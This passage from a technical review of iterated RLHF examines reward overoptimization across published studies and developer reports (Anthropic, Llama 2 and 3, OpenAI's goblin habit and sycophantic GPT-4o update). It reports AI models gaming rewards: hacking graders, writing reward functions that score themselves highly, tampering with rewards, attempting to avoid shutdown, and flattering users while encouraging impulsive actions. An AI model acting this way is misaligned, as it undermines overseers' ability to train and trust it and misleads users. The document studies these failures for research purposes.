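Those demonstrations came from *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), which had a less reassuring result. Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned four models on more than 1,000 examples of harmless hacking, such as exploiting the scoring rule for a poem. The models went on to hack in new settings, prefer less knowledgeable graders and write reward functions that gave themselves high scores. One of them, GPT-4.1, also showed unrelated misalignment, including attempts to avoid being shut down. A narrow habit doesn't easily explain the preference for graders that are easier to fool. But the researchers taught the hacking by imitation and didn't then train the models on a corrected reward, so the experiment shows how hacking spreads but doesn't test whether it persists after the reward is changed.

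The tampering in Denison and colleagues' experiment was rare, but it too is evidence for a broader disposition, because the model had never trained in that environment. The switch from blocked tricks to working ones in Beigi and colleagues' programming experiment is weaker evidence, because ordinary reinforcement would produce the same result. The model trained for another 60 steps while the remaining trick still earned reward.

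When MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model in its training prompt that hacking was acceptable, it still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on other tasks fell by 75 to 90%. The way training presents hacking can therefore greatly affect how much misalignment on other tasks comes with it. Training a model to have good character beforehand doesn't reliably prevent hacking, either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models trained this way still learned to hack when reinforcement learning rewarded it.

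Padding and stock openings in iterated RLHF are easier to explain as habits, since a policy can learn them without representing the reward model. Wolf and colleagues measured scores rather than particular behaviors, so the failed recoveries they report don't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to tell a policy that pads its answers that its grader gives extra points for invented references, which users don't want. A policy with only a padding habit would keep writing summaries, while one that seeks reward would start inventing references.

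## What developers have reported from repeated rounds with human labels

Most developers who have described several rounds of RLHF with human labelers reset the policy's weights each round and keep the comparisons from earlier rounds. Both choices did best in simulations by Wolf and colleagues, and the developers report improvement from round to round. But several of them also train each new policy on answers that earlier policies wrote, so behavior learned in earlier rounds can persist after a reset. Their reports rarely compare reward model scores with human judgment in every round, so it is hard to tell whether overoptimization decreased.

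### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) introduced iterated RLHF for language assistants in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had noticed that their reward models became less reliable as answers improved. Among pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, the model predicted the labeler's choice less accurately as the threshold rose. The researchers give three reasons: good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two high scores tend to be close together. New labels directly address only the shortage of good answers.

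The researchers also split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. A policy optimized against one model got similar scores from both until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model it was training against scored it higher than the other did.

To get more data at high scores, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers chat with it and compare its answers, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. They then trained new reward models and policies on all the comparisons. They repeated this about once a week for roughly five weeks.

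| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several answers (usually 16), picked by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

The weekly rounds supplied 19% of the helpfulness comparisons. An average week added less than 5% to the existing data, so the training data changed only slightly from one refit to the next.

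In each round, the developers trained a new policy from the same starting model instead of continuing from the last policy. That model had 52 billion parameters and had learned to behave as if every conversation began with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The KL penalty did little to keep the policy close to it. The coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. Restarting probably did much more than the penalty to limit drift over several rounds.

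Bai and colleagues worried that RLHF would make the policy's answers less varied, which would make the new comparisons less diverse. They therefore deployed several policies at once, from different rounds and different points in training. If the newest policy pads every answer, labelers can still compare one of its answers with a plain one from an older policy and indicate which they prefer.

### Newer comparisons without more comparisons

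Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to those trained only on the earlier data. But the weekly policies were trained with about 20% more comparisons and better settings. To remove these advantages, Bai and colleagues trained two more policies with identical settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One policy's reward model learned only from comparisons of the initial model's answers, while the other's learned from an even mix of the three sources in the table. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mix.

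This is good evidence from human labelers that newer answers help even when the number of labels stays the same. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because a third of the mix consisted of the best of several answers from the initial model, with no RLHF policy involved. The two policies also trained on partly different prompts, since the researchers drew prompts from each dataset separately. Bai and colleagues also expect that their crowdworkers improved over the project, which would favor the later labels.

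After the weekly rounds, the reward model still greatly overestimated how much crowdworkers would prefer the final policy to its starting point. Part of the gap arose because the policy in training added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, while in the test, the two models being compared wrote all the replies. Scoring the test conversations themselves closed a significant part of the gap. The rest could be overoptimization, but without a matching comparison from the first round, there is no way to tell whether the weekly rounds reduced it.

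Some early policies learned to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this, because crowdworkers had produced the harmlessness data by trying to provoke the model and picking the more harmful of two answers. These comparisons taught the model what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply to a difficult request looks like. The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts when training the policy. Crowdworkers also often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, and they could repeat this mistake in every new batch of labels.

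### Lost rhymes in Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open language models, describes five successive versions of a chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Labelers compared answers in weekly batches and supplied about 1.4 million comparisons in total. Before training each new version, Meta collected comparisons of the latest version's answers to keep the reward model accurate.

The early versions used rejection sampling, in which the latest model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the next version was trained to imitate those picks. The team added PPO only after V4.

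Through V3, the answers selected for training came only from the previous version. V3 was better overall, but it struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming poems. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. They report that this solved the problem but give no figures.

They describe the loss as forgetting, which usually means that new training has overwritten something in a model's weights, but that may not have happened here. While discussing sampling temperature, they mention that each new version started from "the base model". If so, V3 didn't inherit V2's weights and could learn from V2 only through the selected answers. If V2 rhymed slightly less well than V1, or if the reward model's scores didn't reflect rhyme, V3 had fewer good rhymes to imitate.

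Reusing an earlier version's answers can pass on exploits as well as abilities, because the new model is trained to imitate what the old policy did. Bringing back V1's best answers could restore an exploit along with the ability to rhyme, unless the newest reward model rescores those answers and rejects the ones that contain the exploit.

### How well selection removes an exploit

Suppose an earlier policy writes ten answers to each prompt, and the next policy imitates the highest-scoring one. The table shows the share of selected answers that are padded, assuming each answer is padded independently of the others.

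| Padded answers from the earlier policy | Reward model always prefers padding | Reward model ignores padding | Reward model always prefers plain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 5% | about 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 99% | about 100% | 99% | 90% |

A corrected reward model removes almost all of the padding if half of the earlier policy's answers are unpadded. If only 1% are unpadded, most prompts have no unpadded answer to select, and 90% of the selected answers are still padded. As in the experiments with repaired test programs, the correction works much better before most answers use the exploit.

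If the reward model still prefers padding, selection spreads it quickly. One round raises the share from 5% to 40%, and a second round with the same error raises it to 99%. Yet each round's optimization looks mild. Picking the best of ten answers moves the distribution by at most

log 10 − 9/10 ≈ 1.4 nats

from the policy that wrote them. A small KL divergence within each round therefore gives little protection when successive reward models share an error and each policy imitates the one before.

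### Six rounds of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, in each of which both the reward model and the policy start again from a pretrained model. The team trains the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. For each prompt, they then sample 10 to 30 answers, usually from the best policy of the previous round, and use the reward model to select one. The new policy is trained to imitate the selected answers along with other data. The team then trains it with DPO directly on the most recent comparisons. They also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute and performed better.

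Early on, the team noticed too many emojis and exclamation points in its mostly model-generated training data. It used rules to remove or change such examples, and limited the share of answers with overused phrases such as "I'm sorry". The team doesn't trace these habits to the reward model, so they may not have been exploits of it. But it evidently didn't rely on new preference labels alone to remove them. Such rules work only for habits that someone has noticed and can describe.

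One of their quality filters keeps an answer if the reward model ranks it in the top quarter or if a Llama 3 model gives it full marks. The two judgments often disagree, and accepting either one finds more of the good answers, but it could also let through exploits that only one of the models rates highly.

Labelers could also edit the answer they preferred, and the reward model learned to rank the edited version above both originals. These edits could help correct exploits. For example, if a policy ends every answer with a summary, a labeler can delete one, creating a comparison that sampling from the policy would almost never produce.

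The Llama 3 team also found that training the largest model on its own programming answers without an outside check didn't help and sometimes made it worse. The team then ran the generated code and tests, asked the model to fix its errors, and kept only the examples that passed every check.

### Goblins across several GPT models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that was rewarded in training and appeared in several generations of the models behind ChatGPT. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

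OpenAI traced the habit to the training for "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose. The reward for this personality tended to favor creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as other responses.

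The reward applied only when the prompt asked for a nerdy style, but during training the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI also found many examples containing these words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which the reward makes a word more common, the model's outputs become SFT data, and training on that data makes the word more common still.

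GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5. The habit seems to have carried over through reused outputs, but the faulty reward may also still have been in use, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but it doesn't report testing either change alone. It also doesn't describe the reward as a model refitted to new human labels, so the case is evidence about how a habit can spread, but not about whether refitting would have stopped it.

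### When users' approval is part of the reward

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) follows a chatbot for social conversation through 15 versions. The developers repeatedly trained reward models and ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. At version 12, a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new chatbot higher more than 70% of the time, but engagement fell in the A/B test. The reward model's scores also diverged sharply from those of another reward model trained on internal traffic. The developers attribute the failure to overfitting to the user traffic in the training data.

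This happened after eleven earlier versions, so a long series of updates doesn't guarantee that the next one will avoid overoptimization. Engagement is an imperfect standard because it measures how much people use a chatbot, and answers could have become worse in other versions without lowering it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to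 too much focus on short-term feedback.

A small example shows how a new mix of rewards can have this effect. Let a be the weight on user feedback:

total reward = (1 − a) · main reward + a · feedback reward

Suppose that agreeing with a mistaken user lowers the main reward by 1 point but raises the feedback reward by 2, and that the total gives the feedback reward a weight of a and the main reward a weight of 1 − a. Agreeing then lowers the total by 0.4 points when a is 0.2, but raises it by 0.2 points when a is 0.4. Only the weights have changed, so the GPT-4o update doesn't isolate the effect of refitting a reward model.

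OpenAI's checks before release also had a weakness. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users. User approval was therefore part of both the reward and the test, so the test could easily miss an error that the reward encouraged.

OpenAI fixed the problem by going back to an earlier version of the model rather than collecting new comparisons and training the sycophantic version further, so the case provides no evidence about whether another round would have removed the behavior. OpenAI says that it starts each round of post-training from a pretrained model and that existing models write some of the answers in its SFT data, so its updates also combine new training with reused outputs.

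### Other recent reports

Some newer reports describe the same reuse of outputs with less human labeling. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) covers a model that handles text and images. After each reinforcement learning run, the developers gave the newest model difficult prompts, kept its correct answers and added them to the SFT data for the next version. They did this four times and report consistent improvement. They checked correctness automatically and used text filters to remove endless repetition and overthinking, which can occur even in correct answers.

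*Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes another model for text and images, whose developers used a reward model to select outputs for a second round of SFT and reinforcement learning. In one comparison, an extra round raised the average score on mathematics tests from 60.37 to 62.24. Tests with definite answers can measure gains in accuracy, but they wouldn't reveal an exploit such as padding.

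Other developers avoid refitting a reward model. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) optimizes the policy against one publicly available reward model, with a penalty for long answers and no new human labels. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning without a learned reward model, on tasks where programs can check the answers. Its two runs start from different SFT models and share no weights.

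### Why the published record is hard to interpret

Developers change many things between rounds to improve the product. The Llama 3 team used harder prompts as the model improved, adjusted the training data mix and averaged the weights of models from different experiments. They also began collecting some non-English labels before pretraining had finished, so the underlying model changed too. An improvement from the first round to the sixth therefore can't be credited to the refitted reward model alone.

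Developers seldom publish failed runs. *Llama 2* gives the loss of rhyming only a few sentences, and the failed GPT-4o update became public because OpenAI had already released it. If a policy collapses in an internal test, its developers can fix the procedure and publish only the version that worked, so published reports probably make repeated rounds look more reliable than they are.

Without a fixed gold reward, developers also lack a constant standard for comparing rounds. The Llama 2 team checked their reward models against another one trained on public preference data. They hadn't yet seen the scores diverge and suggested that repeated updates might be helping to prevent divergence. But they report no comparison run without the updates, and their main reward models were also trained on some public data, so the models could share errors. GPT-4 preferred the latest Llama 2 version to ChatGPT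 more than 60% of the time, a smaller advantage than the team's own reward models gave it.

Human evaluation avoids some of these problems but is least reliable when the models are closely matched, as policies from successive rounds often are. In Llama 2's human evaluation, agreement between raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was lower when two models had similar win rates. Developers could reduce the effect of changing standards by saving answers from every round and having the same people judge them all at the end, without knowing which round each came from.
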